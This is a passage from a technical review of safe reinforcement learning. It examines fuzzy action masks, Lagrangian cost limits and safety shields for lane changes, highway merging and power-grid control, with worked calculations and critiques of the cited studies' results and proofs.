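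This makes the mask easy to verify, because an engineer can write down its boundary and compare it with the physics, as the table does for four situations. The last column gives the steady braking the follower needs to avoid a collision, v²/2d for closing speed v and gap d, assuming the car ahead holds its speed and the follower reacts instantly.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Permission | Mask at 0.5 | Braking needed (m/s²) |
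|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.40 | Forbidden | 0.9 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.67 | Allowed | 0.7 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.80 | Allowed | 3.8 |
| 23 | 20 | 0.52 | Allowed | 8.7 |

The only lane change the mask forbids would make the follower brake gently, but the last one it allows would require braking about as hard as a car can on a dry road. With a reaction time of one second, the follower would close 20 of the 23 metres before starting to brake. A closing speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is not unusual on a motorway without a speed limit.

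The sensible-sounding rule fails because 23 metres falls just outside "short" at this threshold, and no closing speed can make up for that when AND takes the smaller degree. A second rule about very fast followers would help, as would a single fuzzy set for the braking the follower needs. The check that exposes the problem is based on mechanics, though, and would work equally well on a non-fuzzy mask.

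The threshold also brings back the abrupt cutoff that fuzzy sets were meant to remove. With a follower closing at 6 metres per second, the mask blocks the lane change at a gap of 22.4 metres and allows it at 22.6, so a small sensor error can reverse the decision.

### A graded mask can be outweighed

A graded mask multiplies each action's probability by its degree of permission. Suppose the policy gives changing left a probability of 0.5, keeping lane 0.3 and changing right 0.2. Changing left has a permission of 0.4, and the other two actions have a permission of 1. The products are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing them by their total of 0.7 gives new probabilities of about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29.

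Keeping lane is now the most likely choice, but the car may still make the doubtful change to the left. If it meets this situation five times, the probability that it changes left at least once is about 81%.

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the same arithmetic with probabilities in place of fuzzy degrees. A logic program computes the probability that each action is safe, and the shielded policy is

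π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s,a) / P(safe|s)

where the last term is the chance that the original policy would pick a safe action in state s. They proved that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. If the 0.4 in the example were a true probability of safety, the chance of an unsafe action would fall from 30% to 17%. That is a real improvement, but it is a long way from a hard safety claim.

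For a fuzzy mask, the same algebra gives a weaker guarantee, that the average permission of the chosen actions cannot fall. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how well the permissions correspond to danger, and in the table above they correspond poorly.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) points out that the 2023 method checks only the next low-level action, and that writing future steps into the logic program can be cumbersome. A fuzzy rule about the current gap also ignores later steps unless its inputs include a prediction.

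Training can also undo a graded mask. Multiplying a probability by 0.4 is the same as adding ln 0.4, or about −0.92, to the action's score before the softmax. If changing left earns enough reward, policy-gradient updates can raise its score by 0.92 and cancel the mask completely. A graded mask also has little effect on a policy that is already confident. With a probability of 0.99 for changing left and a permission of only 0.1, the car still changes left 91% of the time. Only a permission of exactly 0 cannot be cancelled by training, because it adds minus infinity to the score.

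Q-learning has no action probabilities to multiply by the permission, and multiplying the Q-values instead can make a doubtful action more attractive. If the doubtful action has a Q-value of −10, a permission of 0.4 raises it to −4. A designer would have to subtract a penalty that grows as permission falls, or go back to a threshold.

A mask can combine the two designs by setting the permission to 0 wherever a physical check fails and using graded permissions everywhere else. The hard safety claim would then depend only on the physical check. The fuzzy rules would guide the policy's choice among the actions that pass, where a poorly chosen membership function would reduce comfort or cause delay.

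### A fuzzy mask for lane changes

*Fuzzy Action-Masked Reinforcement Learning Behavior Planning for Highly Automated Driving* gave the technique its name in driving. Rudolf, Gao and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented their paper at a control and robotics conference in Xiamen in April 2022. According to Delavari and colleagues, the design uses fuzzy masks to bring knowledge of traffic rules into a parameterised deep Q-network, a variant of DQN for decisions that combine a choice from a list with a number.

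To change lanes, the car must pick both a lane and an acceleration, and the right acceleration depends on the lane. Lin, Liu and Zheng (2024) note in *Discretionary Lane-Change Decision and Control via Parameterized Soft Actor-Critic* that most studies leave the acceleration to a conventional car-following model. Researchers at Tencent proposed the parameterised network in 2018 so that a single policy could learn both.

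It uses two neural networks. The first looks at the state s and proposes a continuous value x for every manoeuvre k, such as an acceleration to go with each lane choice. The second estimates a Q-value for each manoeuvre together with its proposed value, and the car carries out the best pair:

choose the k with the highest Q(s, k, xₖ)

Suppose the first network outputs an acceleration of −1 metre per second squared for keeping lane and +0.5 for changing left, and the second scores these combinations 5 and 7. Without a mask, the car changes left while accelerating gently. If the mask excludes changing left, the car keeps its lane and slows down. Training updates the second network with much the same target as an ordinary DQN, and adjusts the first to output accelerations that the second scores highly.

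The fuzzy mask of Rudolf and colleagues restricts only lane changes. According to Delavari and colleagues, its membership functions prohibit manoeuvres such as overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic, while the longitudinal values, which control acceleration and braking, stay unmasked. The word "prohibit" suggests a cut-off rather than graded permissions, but Delavari and colleagues give neither the functions nor a threshold in their summary.

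Such a mask offers limited protection because it leaves the longitudinal values unmasked. A car that keeps its lane can still accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Even an approved lane change can become dangerous, because its effect on the follower depends on how the car changes speed. If a follower is 30 metres behind and closing at 4 metres per second, it needs to brake at less than 0.3 metres per second squared. If the car also brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds while changing lane, the gap shrinks to 16 metres, the closing speed rises to 10 metres per second, and the follower must then brake at about 3 metres per second squared.

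A more complete design would pick the manoeuvre first and then limit the acceleration to values that are safe for that manoeuvre. The continuous masks that Stolz and colleagues published two years later could impose this limit, if the safe range can be computed.

The group tested its planner on motorway merging in CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios for comparing motion planners, and the mask made training converge faster. Merging is a demanding test for these rules. In dense traffic every gap may count as short, so a mask against cutting in could leave the car waiting at the end of the slip road. The rule against passing on the right also needs an exception, since German law lets drivers on an acceleration lane outside towns go faster than traffic on the main carriageway. Fuzzy sets can't supply that exception, so someone has to know about it and write it into the rules.

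Faster convergence is weak evidence of safety. Delavari and colleagues mention no collision figures for the fuzzy mask, and they do not say how much faster training converged. Not every mask speeds up training, as their own steering mask slowed it down.

A low collision rate in simulation is evidence for a fuzzy mask only when compared with the rate for a policy without one. Lin and colleagues trained a policy to choose both lane and acceleration on a straight two-lane road one kilometre long, with a reward that penalised collisions. The policy and a model predictive controller both had a collision rate of 0% on this task, so a fuzzy mask could hardly have improved the result on such a simple road.

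The idea does not seem to have spread far. The university's library record lists a single citation for the work of Rudolf and colleagues. Three years after it appeared, *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, masks had served only to exclude invalid actions. The Karlsruhe mask had already gone further by covering overtaking on the right, which is possible but illegal.

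### Fuzzy rules as advice and as weights in the reward

Other researchers use fuzzy rules without forbidding any actions. KoGuN, a system by Zhang and colleagues, uses them to give an untrained agent a head start. People write a few rough rules, and the strength of each rule becomes a preference for one action. If several rules favour the same action, only the strongest counts. A neural network then corrects these preferences, and a softmax turns a weighted sum of the original and corrected preferences into probabilities.

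The weight on the original rules starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.1 during training. All preferences initially lie between 0 and 1, and the softmax divides them by a temperature of 0.1, which magnifies differences tenfold. Early on, a rule at full strength can add 7 to an action's score and the network at most 3, so the rules outweigh the network in any direct conflict. By the end, if training has left the rule's own weights unchanged, the rule adds 1 and the network up to 9, which can make the network's preferred action about 3,000 times as likely as the rule's.

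Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN on pole balancing, two versions of a lunar landing task and the game Flappy Bird, running each test five times. KoGuN needed far fewer updates to learn than plain PPO, even though its rules alone performed poorly. The advantage was clearest when the pole-balancing task gave a reward only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. Even then, KoGuN found good policies with only six rules, whereas plain PPO hardly learned.

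This schedule makes sense for advice that may be wrong. A safety rule would need the opposite, because under this schedule it would have the least influence in the finished car. The driver correcting a drift was only an example of how to write such rules, and none of the tests involved driving.

KoGuN also adjusts weights on the rules and on their individual conditions during training, which effectively changes the membership functions. In the pole-balancing test, this sped up learning compared with fixed rules. But "large" may no longer mean what the person who wrote the rule intended. Researchers still use the approach. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), for example, describes a controller that favours the actions with the most support from its weighted rules.

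In *Safe and efficient DRL driving policies using fuzzy logic*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply fuzzy rules to the reward for urban lane changes. Their fuzzy controller uses the driving situation to set two weights, one for safety and one for the gain from changing lane, and they train the policy on the weighted reward.

The weights determine how much risk is worth taking. With the gain of 1 and collision penalty of 50 used earlier, equal weights set the limit on acceptable collision risk at 2%. Illustrative weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for gain lower that limit to 0.5%, while weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for gain raise it to 3%. By changing the weights, fuzzy rules can make a policy accept more risk in some situations than in others.

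The results show the same trade-off between speed and safety. With the fuzzy rules, travel efficiency improved by an average of 19% over four simulated scenarios, but the accident rate rose by 4%. Han, Ma and colleagues present this as an improvement on strategies that put safety first, and say that safety is still ensured. The 4% could be a relative increase, which means one extra accident for every 25, or it could mean percentage points, which means four extra crashes per hundred drives, a rate no road authority would accept.

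Some designs also use fuzzy methods inside the learning algorithm. *Fuz-RL* (2026) uses fuzzy measures to estimate values under uncertainty, and others use fuzzy rules to set the limit on expected harm.

### Fuzzy control in power grids

Fuzzy rules have been used for longer in energy control, mostly in small systems such as home batteries and microgrids (local networks that can run on their own). One way to combine them with RL is fuzzy Q-learning, which stores values for each rule and blends the values of the rules that apply, instead of needing a separate value for every state as ordinary Q-learning does.

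Take the 50% battery charge from above, which is "low" to degree 0.54 and, by subtraction, "not low" to degree 0.46. Suppose the rule for "low" currently rates charging at 3 kilowatts highest, and the rule for "not low" prefers discharging at 2 kilowatts. The controller takes the weighted average:

0.54 × 3 + 0.46 × (−2) = 0.7 kilowatts of charging

The controller then compares the result with its estimate, as in ordinary Q-learning, and corrects each rule's value in proportion to the rule's strength. With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of charging under "low" rises by 0.054 and the value of discharging under "not low" rises by 0.046. The two rules cover every charge level from 0 to 100%, and what the controller learns at 50% carries over to 49% and 51%.

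Averaging works for a battery because a power level between two reasonable ones is usually reasonable too, but it fails for choices that have no sensible middle. Averaging a rule for passing an obstacle on the left with one for passing it on the right would steer the vehicle straight at it. Decisions to open different power lines can't be averaged either.

Newer versions replace the stored values with trainable networks. *Reinforcement learning with Takagi-Sugeno-Kang fuzzy systems* (2023) applies the principles of DQN to a fuzzy system structured as a neural network, so training can adjust its rules. It tests this version on pole balancing, a very different task from running a power grid.

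Fuzzy energy management often uses no RL. Cavus and colleagues, for example, simulated a home system with solar panels, a battery and a grid connection. One rule gives charging a high priority when the battery is low and demand is high, and another lowers that priority when the battery is full and hot. The priorities feed into an optimisation that divides the power at least cost, and a neural network adds forecasts of demand and battery condition.

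With forecasts, the system cut operating costs by 25.7% compared with a conventional controller and by 17.5% compared with fuzzy rules alone, which implies that the rules themselves saved about 10%. The conventional controller was easy to beat because it used the battery only as a last resort. The stated battery capacity of 16.2 kilowatt-hours also comes from mistakenly converting 4,500 milliampere-hours into coulombs, which measure charge, not energy. That capacity is plausible for a home battery, so the simulation may still be reasonable, but the savings need confirmation on a properly specified system.

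The most useful detail for safety is that Cavus and colleagues set the battery's charge limits, 15% and 90%, as an ordinary inequality constraint outside the fuzzy rules. The rules only determine how strongly to charge within that range. In *Fuzzy Logic-based Online Energy Management System for Residential Microgrids*, Wu, Li and colleagues also use fuzzy logic to pursue a goal, the lowest electricity cost, rather than to enforce a safety limit.

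### Why grid masks are crisp

No one appears to have published a fuzzy action mask for an RL controller on a power grid. Grid researchers use crisp masks, in which an action is either available or not. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), the mask stops the controller from opening lines that are already open, pushing generators past their rated limits or leaving the permitted voltage range. For buildings, *Action Masking for Safer Model-Free Building Energy Management* describes a mask that prevents charging a full battery and keeps the cooling on above 26.5 °C. The masked controller kept comfort close to that of a conventional rule-based controller at lower cost, while RL without a mask saved money but reduced comfort.

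*A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) identifies five algorithms as the most prominent in the field. These take another approach, limiting expected cost.

Grid limits are already numerical, so a membership function adds little. An engineer could define "heavily loaded" as a fuzzy set whose membership rises linearly from 0 at a line loading of 0.9 to 1 at a loading of 1. With a membership threshold of 0.5, the resulting mask would just forbid loadings above 0.95. Grid designers tend to choose such a number directly. In the topology controllers that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed, the learned policy takes over only when the highest line loading passes a threshold, which averages about 0.93.

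Grid software can also calculate what an action will do before taking it. The rule-based controller in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) simulates all 208 of its candidate actions whenever a line is loaded above 0.9, and picks the valid one with the lowest predicted loading. It compares the predicted loadings directly, so it doesn't need a rule for whether a loading of 1.02 counts as high. A car can't predict as reliably whether the driver behind it will brake, so there is more reason to use rules of thumb in driving.

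Fuzzy rules might still be useful in power grids for preferences that have no agreed limit, such as switching less often or putting less strain on an ageing transformer. A graded mask would suit these preferences because overruling one occasionally does not do much harm.

### Readable rules, hand-set numbers

The strongest argument for fuzzy rules is that people can read them. A traffic lawyer can object to a rule such as "IF the follower is closing fast AND the gap is short", but could not do the same with a million network weights. For this reason, some researchers now extract rules from trained policies. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) group the states a policy encounters and fit a simple formula to its actions in each group to produce IF-THEN rules. Others build the rules into the policy, as *An interpretable deep learning decision making framework* does with a fuzzy neural network for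 lane changes.

Extracted rules only approximate the network's policy, so a proof about the rules is certain to hold for the car only if the rules, rather than the network, drive it. The rules also become harder to read as their number grows. If each input is described with three words, such as "low", "medium" and "high", two inputs need nine rules to cover every combination. A car that considers its own speed plus the distance and speed of six neighbours has 13 inputs and would need about 1.6 million rules.

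Designers therefore write a few rules and leave most combinations uncovered. A mask built from prohibitions allows any action that no rule forbids. The hard guarantees that Krasowski and colleagues describe require a mask that allows only verified actions, so a short list of fuzzy prohibitions cannot provide them, even if each rule is well written.

Fuzzy sets let a designer encode "slowly" before anyone has settled what it means in law, and a graded mask can distinguish a clear breach from a marginal one. This is a weaker argument for fuzzy masks than it looks, because a car either passes on the right or does not, and a court will judge that one act. German courts have put numbers on the rule about slow queues, generally allowing a queue speed of up to about 60 km/h and a speed difference of up to 20 km/h. A crisp mask can use such figures directly. If there are none, a fuzzy mask substitutes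 the designer's judgement for the court's, so its numbers should be open to challenge.

*Fusion of Microgrid Control with Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (She, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes fuzzy controllers as easy to set up, with no need for a physical model of the equipment. It also reports that their membership functions need elaborate tuning, and that the controllers are hard to scale up and cannot cope with new kinds of uncertainty. Working without a model makes the rules easier to write, but it also explains the lack of proof. A designer who has no model of how a following vehicle brakes can still write a rule about short gaps, but has nothing to check the rule against.

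## Limits on expected harm, with fuzzy rules setting the limit

An action mask requires someone to decide in advance which actions are unacceptable. A designer can instead leave every action available, measure the harm the policy causes, and limit its average. The designer then has to choose the limit. Researchers at Hunan University in China have used fuzzy rules to set it for a car merging onto a motorway, based on the traffic and how much risk the passenger will accept.

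### A price for harm that training adjusts

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives every step a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the expected value and d is the cost limit. The usual method combines the two parts into one expression, using a number λ (the Lagrange multiplier) that may not fall below zero:

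L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and λ to lower it. If a policy's expected cost is above d, the bracket is positive and a large enough λ can make L arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the expected cost is below d, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected reward. The policy with the highest L when λ is chosen to minimize it is therefore the one with the highest expected reward within the limit.

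The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). Stepping downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is the step size. The multiplier rises while the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. With an ordinary penalty, the designer has to guess that price.

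The lane change from earlier gains 1 and carries a 1% risk of collision. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.001 expected collisions per decision. The policy changes lane while 1 − 0.01λ is positive, that is, while λ is below 100. Suppose λ starts at 50 and α is 1,000. While the car changes lane, the expected cost is 0.01, so each update adds 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 to λ. After six updates λ is 104 and the car stays in its lane. The expected cost is then 0, and each update subtracts 1 until λ reaches 99 and the lane changes resume. From then on, the car changes lane during one update in ten, so the expected cost averages exactly 0.001.

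Only the average of the policies over training is right, so an engineer who stops training gets either a car that never changes lane or one that exceeds the limit tenfold. The best policy would change lane at random one time in ten. Neural networks change more gradually, but they also oscillate. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy violates the constraint if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly.

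Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the swings by showing that the standard update is a form of integral control, which adds up past errors. It keeps raising λ while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already dropping fast. λ therefore peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and pushes the cost too far below it. They added one term that responds to the size of the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats both earlier updates as special cases. It leaves tests on real robots and safety-critical systems to future work.

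Some researchers replace the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can make the oscillation worse. The network may assign too large a multiplier to safe states near a hazard, and as the policy changes it may lose the multipliers it learned for states that are still dangerous.

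These swings matter most when training happens outside a simulator. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that Lagrangian methods may not suit problems where safety during training is crucial.

### Why a good average can hide bad trips

Even after training has settled, λ controls only the expected cost, which is an average over runs, so it doesn't guarantee that any single run stays within the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that measuring this average exactly would take infinitely many runs, so in practice researchers estimate it from a finite number.

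Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured conditional value at risk, which here is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. If a policy has no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in the other 10, its average cost is 10, but the average for its worst 10% is 100. The multiplier cannot correct for these costly runs because its update depends only on the overall average.

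Five standard algorithms were tested with a cost limit of 25 on three simulated navigation tasks in which a robot has to avoid hazards. The worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, although they had been trained to keep their average cost within it. On the task where all five algorithms could be compared, three earned similar rewards and had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the limit. Only one algorithm got its average below 25, but it earned about a ninth of the reward those three did, and its worst tenth of runs still had a cost of 139.

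On the navigation task with dense hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraints, including some aimed directly at the worst runs, but the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst runs without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works only where a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. Merging into traffic seems closer to the navigation tasks, since the hazards lie on the route the car has to take.

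A limit on total harm over a whole run may be the wrong kind of constraint for preventing accidents. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), limits on a whole run suit quantities such as total energy use, but avoiding accidents and damage requires constraints at every step.

### From a passenger's preference to a cost limit

The Hunan system, described in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), combines a limit on expected harm with a check at each step. It sets the limit between 0 and 0.1 using Mamdani inference, a standard way to get a number from fuzzy rules. Nine rules link the limit to a risk preference from 0 to 100% and a traffic density from 0.5 to 1.

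| Risk preference | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Medium limit | Small limit | Small limit |
| Neutral | Large limit | Medium limit | Small limit |
| Aggressive | Large limit | Large limit | Medium limit |

Their worked example has a preference of 45% and a density of 0.57. The first step finds how well each word fits the inputs. With straight lines between the corner points they describe, a density of 0.57 is "low" to degree 0.65 and "medium" to degree 0.35. The preference is partly conservative and partly neutral, and their published results imply degrees of 0.25 for "conservative" and at least 0.65 for "neutral". Each rule then fires with the smaller of its two degrees:

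conservative and medium density: small limit, 0.25

conservative and low density: medium limit, 0.25

neutral and medium density: medium limit, 0.35

neutral and low density: large limit, 0.65

Two rules give a medium limit, and medium takes the higher of their strengths. The strengths are therefore 0.25 for small, 0.35 for medium and 0.65 for large.

The last step, defuzzification, turns these strengths into one number. "Small", "medium" and "large" are fuzzy sets, each drawn as a shape over the range from 0 to 0.1. The software cuts off each shape at its strength, overlays the three, and finds the centroid, the point on the axis where the combined shape would balance, which here is 0.0595. As a rough check, placing all of "small" at 0, "medium" at 0.05 and "large" at 0.1 gives a weighted average of 0.066.

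The table and the text disagree on one rule. In the table, an aggressive preference in low-density traffic leads to a large limit, but the text gives the same combination as an example of a small limit. The text is probably wrong, because the table's version fits the pattern of the other rules. The worked example doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its preference of 45% doesn't count as aggressive. Because such errors can occur, readable rules help only if someone compares them with what the software does.

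Taking the centroid also keeps the limit away from the ends of its range. If "small" fell in a straight line from full membership at 0 to none at 0.05, even the most cautious passenger in the heaviest traffic would get a limit of about 0.017. Li, Yuan and colleagues tested four fixed limits (0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001) and got the lowest cost and the highest reward at 0.01. Their fuzzy rules may be unable to set a limit that low, depending on the shape of "small".

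In those tests, the average cost depended strongly on the limit, but the average reward barely changed. An aggressive passenger would therefore accept more risk for almost no extra reward. That leaves little reason to offer anyone a looser limit, and makes it doubtful that the limit should be adjusted to the passenger at all. Li, Yuan and colleagues see the result as an advantage, because a designer can tune safety without giving up reward.

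### One merging decision, step by step

The car starts on a ramp, 80 metres before a 70-metre merging zone. Twice a second it chooses to move left, move right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on unchanged. It receives the relative position and speed of each vehicle it can observe.

The reward includes 0.1 for staying close to the average speed of the traffic and −0.5 for going much faster or slower, plus fixed amounts for safety and for reaching the goal. The cost covers collisions, pointless decisions and risky situations. A situation is risky if the software predicts that the car will collide or run out of ramp, or if it finds the target lane occupied. The lane counts as occupied if a vehicle is within 5 metres of the car along the road and their speeds differ by no more than 1.5 metres per second.

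The policy is a version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions. One network estimates each action's Q-value, and another estimates Q_c, the action's expected future cost. Training favours actions with a high value of Q − λQ_c. Suppose moving left has a Q of 2 and a Q_c of 0.3, and decelerating has a Q of 1.5 and a Q_c of 0.05. With λ at 1, moving left scores 1.7 and decelerating scores 1.45. Raising λ to 3 changes the scores to 1.1 and 1.35, so training then favours decelerating.

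If the policy selects "move left", an MPC controller calculates, before the car acts, how it would follow the centre of the left lane over the next ten time steps. The shield takes the car's predicted position at the fifth step. Assuming that every other vehicle keeps its current speed, it also marks the stretch of road each would cover in ten steps. If the car's predicted position falls inside one of these stretches and is too close to that vehicle sideways, the shield replaces "move left" with "decelerate".

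The shield also stops the car from moving right once it has merged. If a vehicle alongside blocks the target lane and the chosen action is to accelerate or carry on, the shield makes the car decelerate instead so it can look for another gap. The MPC then runs a second time, using the approved action, to produce the steering and acceleration.

This is action replacement, but it does not provide the hard guarantees that Krasowski and colleagues describe. The system does not check whether decelerating is safe, for example when a vehicle is close behind. The second MPC run keeps steering and acceleration within limits but has no collision constraint. Li, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding one in future.

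The marked stretch also shrinks as traffic slows. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the simulator, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second has a stretch of 20 metres. At 2 metres per second the stretch is 2 metres, less than the length of a car. A stationary vehicle has no stretch, so this rule would let the car move left into it. The tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because all vehicles started at 17 to 27 metres per second.

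None of these steps uses the cost limit, which affects only the updates of λ during training and is not an input to the policy. A passenger who switches from conservative to aggressive would therefore need a different trained policy. The updates compare the limit with the cost network's estimates, averaged over states recorded earlier in training, rather than with costs counted trip by trip.

### Results on the simulated ramp

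Li, Yuan and colleagues trained their policies at medium density in highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, and tested them on 400 drives at each density. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its goal with a total cost below 0.5. Each table cell gives results for high, medium and low density, in that order, with collision rates converted to numbers of drives. The first three methods are RL without constraints, and the lattice planner is a conventional method that searches candidate paths. The last three rows add the cost limit, the shield and multi-step learning one at a time to plain soft actor-critic.

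| Method | Success (%) | Collisions in 400 drives | Average cost | Time to merge (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 87.0 / 94.3 / 99.0 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 0.50 / 0.28 / 0.08 | 11.8 / 11.5 / 10.9 |
| Soft actor-critic | 94.5 / 97.5 / 99.2 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.10 | 11.6 / 11.3 / 10.8 |
| PPO | 99.5 / 97.7 / 99.2 | 1 / 7 / 3 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 12.4 / 11.6 / 11.0 |
| Lattice planner | 98.5 / 99.0 / 97.3 | 5 / 4 / 11 | not given | 10.4 / 10.1 / 9.9 |
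| With cost limit | 97.2 / 97.3 / 99.3 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.23 / 0.13 / 0.04 | 12.1 / 11.5 / 11.0 |
| With limit and shield | 98.3 / 98.8 / 98.9 | 4 / 3 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 12.3 / 11.6 / 11.0 |
| Full system | 99.0 / 99.5 / 99.3 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 11.9 / 11.5 / 11.0 |

At high density, the full system succeeded on 99.0% of drives with a collision rate of 0.003, compared with 87.0% and 0.013 for dueling DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. But these results are not strong evidence for constraints, because PPO, with no constraint or shield, succeeded on 99.5% of drives with the same collision rate and a lower average cost, though it took half a second longer to merge. At medium density, PPO did worse than the full system, with seven collisions compared with two.

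Li, Yuan and colleagues write that their method always has a lower collision rate than the baselines, but in their figures it ties with PPO at high density and with dueling DQN at medium and low density. The collision counts are also too small to rank the methods, because a difference of one collision against five in 400 drives could easily be chance.

The lower rows of the table show that adding the cost limit to soft actor-critic reduced collisions from nine to five over 1,200 drives and roughly halved the average cost. But at medium density, where the policy was trained, the cost was still 0.13, above the highest limit the fuzzy rules can set. This comparison is approximate because the limit applies to discounted cost. On this evidence, the Lagrangian method alone did not keep the policy within its limit.

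The shield reduced the average cost to 0.02, but collisions rose from five to eight. Multi-step learning, which updates value estimates from several steps of experience, brought them back to five. The fall in cost is less impressive than it looks because the shield blocks several behaviours that the cost function counts, such as moving right after merging. Success rates also depend partly on this cost. The collision count is the better measure for a passenger, and it was the same for the full system as for the version with only a cost limit.

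It is unclear which tests had the heaviest traffic. Li, Yuan and colleagues set the gap between vehicles to a fixed safety distance plus a factor ρ times the rear vehicle's speed, and they call traffic dense when ρ is above 0.8. At 20 metres per second, a ρ of 0.5 adds 10 metres to the gap and a ρ of 1 adds 20, so the formula as printed gives "high density" traffic the longest gaps. The results don't settle the question, because dueling DQN and soft actor-critic performed worst at "high" density, whereas the lattice planner crashed most at "low". If the formula is correct, the fuzzy rules tighten the limit as traffic gets lighter.

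They also compared the system with a person driving the simulated car using arrow keys. The system merged faster, but that may be partly because few people drive well with arrow keys.

### A theorem that assumes what it should prove

Li, Yuan and colleagues support the shield with a theorem that the expected total cost falls whenever the shield replaces an unsafe action a with its safe substitute a′, i.e. Q_c(s, a) > Q_c(s, a′).

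The proof divides the difference in cost into two parts, one for the current step and one for all later steps. Its argument for the current step is that the original action leads to a collision, so replacing it lowers the cost. For later steps, the proof assumes that the shield keeps replacing unsafe actions and concludes that the cost after a′ is lower at every step. But this conclusion is nearly the same as the claim being proved, and nothing in the argument rules out a substitute action that is safe now but causes problems later.

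Such cases could arise on a ramp. Suppose moving left now would bring the car close to another vehicle, at a cost of 0.2, but leave it safely in its lane afterwards. Decelerating instead costs nothing now but leaves a 50% chance of running out of ramp, at a cost of 1. The "unsafe" action has an expected cost of 0.2, while its replacement has an expected cost of 0.5. The theorem also fails in harmless cases. If the other driver makes room, both actions may cost nothing at every later step, so the replacement's cost is equal rather than lower.

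A second theorem shows that the multiplier λ settles near its best value even if the policy updates are imperfect, as long as the error in each update stays below a fixed bound. For a neural network, nobody knows that bound in advance, and the theorem does not limit collisions even when the errors stay below it.

A cost limit also depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that CMDPs need hand-written definitions of risk and give the policy no guidance towards safer actions. The objection applies to the merging system, where someone had to decide that a lane counts as occupied at 5 metres but free at 6.

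Their alternative lets the learner request advice from a rule-based driver when it is uncertain. It follows that advice for several steps, then must drive alone for a while before requesting more. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, this raised success from 67% to 74% in fairly heavy traffic and from 55% to 61% in the heaviest. Making the car brake to a stop whenever its uncertainty was unusually high raised success in fairly heavy traffic to 76%. They compared the method with ordinary RL but not with a CMDP, so the results do not show that advice works better than a cost limit. Even at 76% success, the car fails at about a quarter of junctions, so it is far from ready for public roads.

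### Fuzzy measures for uncertain conditions

Another weakness of cost limits is that a real car with worse brakes or noisier sensors than the simulated one may have a higher expected cost. Planning for the worst case within some range of such differences would allow for this but, as with robust MPC, would make the car much more cautious. *Fuz-RL*, which Xu Wan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses fuzzy mathematics to try to allow for these differences with less caution than worst-case planning.

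The method relies on fuzzy measures, which differ from fuzzy sets. A fuzzy set describes how well a word fits a value, whereas a fuzzy measure gives a weight to each group of possibilities. With ordinary probabilities, the weight of a group is the sum of the weights of its members. A fuzzy measure allows the group to weigh more or less than that sum. Wan and colleagues use a type in which two separate groups A and B combine as follows:

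m(A and B together) = m(A) + m(B) + k × m(A) × m(B)

A positive k means the combined weight is more than the sum of the separate weights. This form was chosen because disturbances such as sensor noise and a delayed actuator can together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

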